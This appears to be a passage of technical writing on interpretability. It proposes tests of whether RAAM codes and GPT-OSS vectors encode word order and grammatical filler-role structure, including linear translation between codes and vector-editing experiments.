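A more direct test would be to train two RAAMs on the same 250 sentences and fit a linear translation between their codes. With 13 numbers per code, 14 sentences are normally enough to determine the translation, which leaves 236 for testing. If the translation also worked on those, that would be strong evidence that the two codes share a structure. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the squashing function might make the relation between the codes nonlinear.

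The evidence that the network uses the structure is stronger for GPT-OSS, because the model's own later processing responded when McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" to another noun. Their map has a simple form, but its many roles give the researchers considerable freedom. Testing the map on filler-role pairs left out of the fitting limits this freedom, and GPT-OSS passed that test on every task except arithmetic.

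The evidence on whether the structure depends on the decoder is less complete. Word positions described the full stop's vector best whether a new decoder had to recover the words or the grammar, so the record of word order does not depend on one decoder. The main evidence for grammatical roles comes from editing vectors throughout the sentence, and only GPT-OSS itself read the edited vectors. To test those roles with another reader, researchers could train a new decoder only on unedited sentences to name the noun that "polite" describes, then check whether the same edits change its answer.
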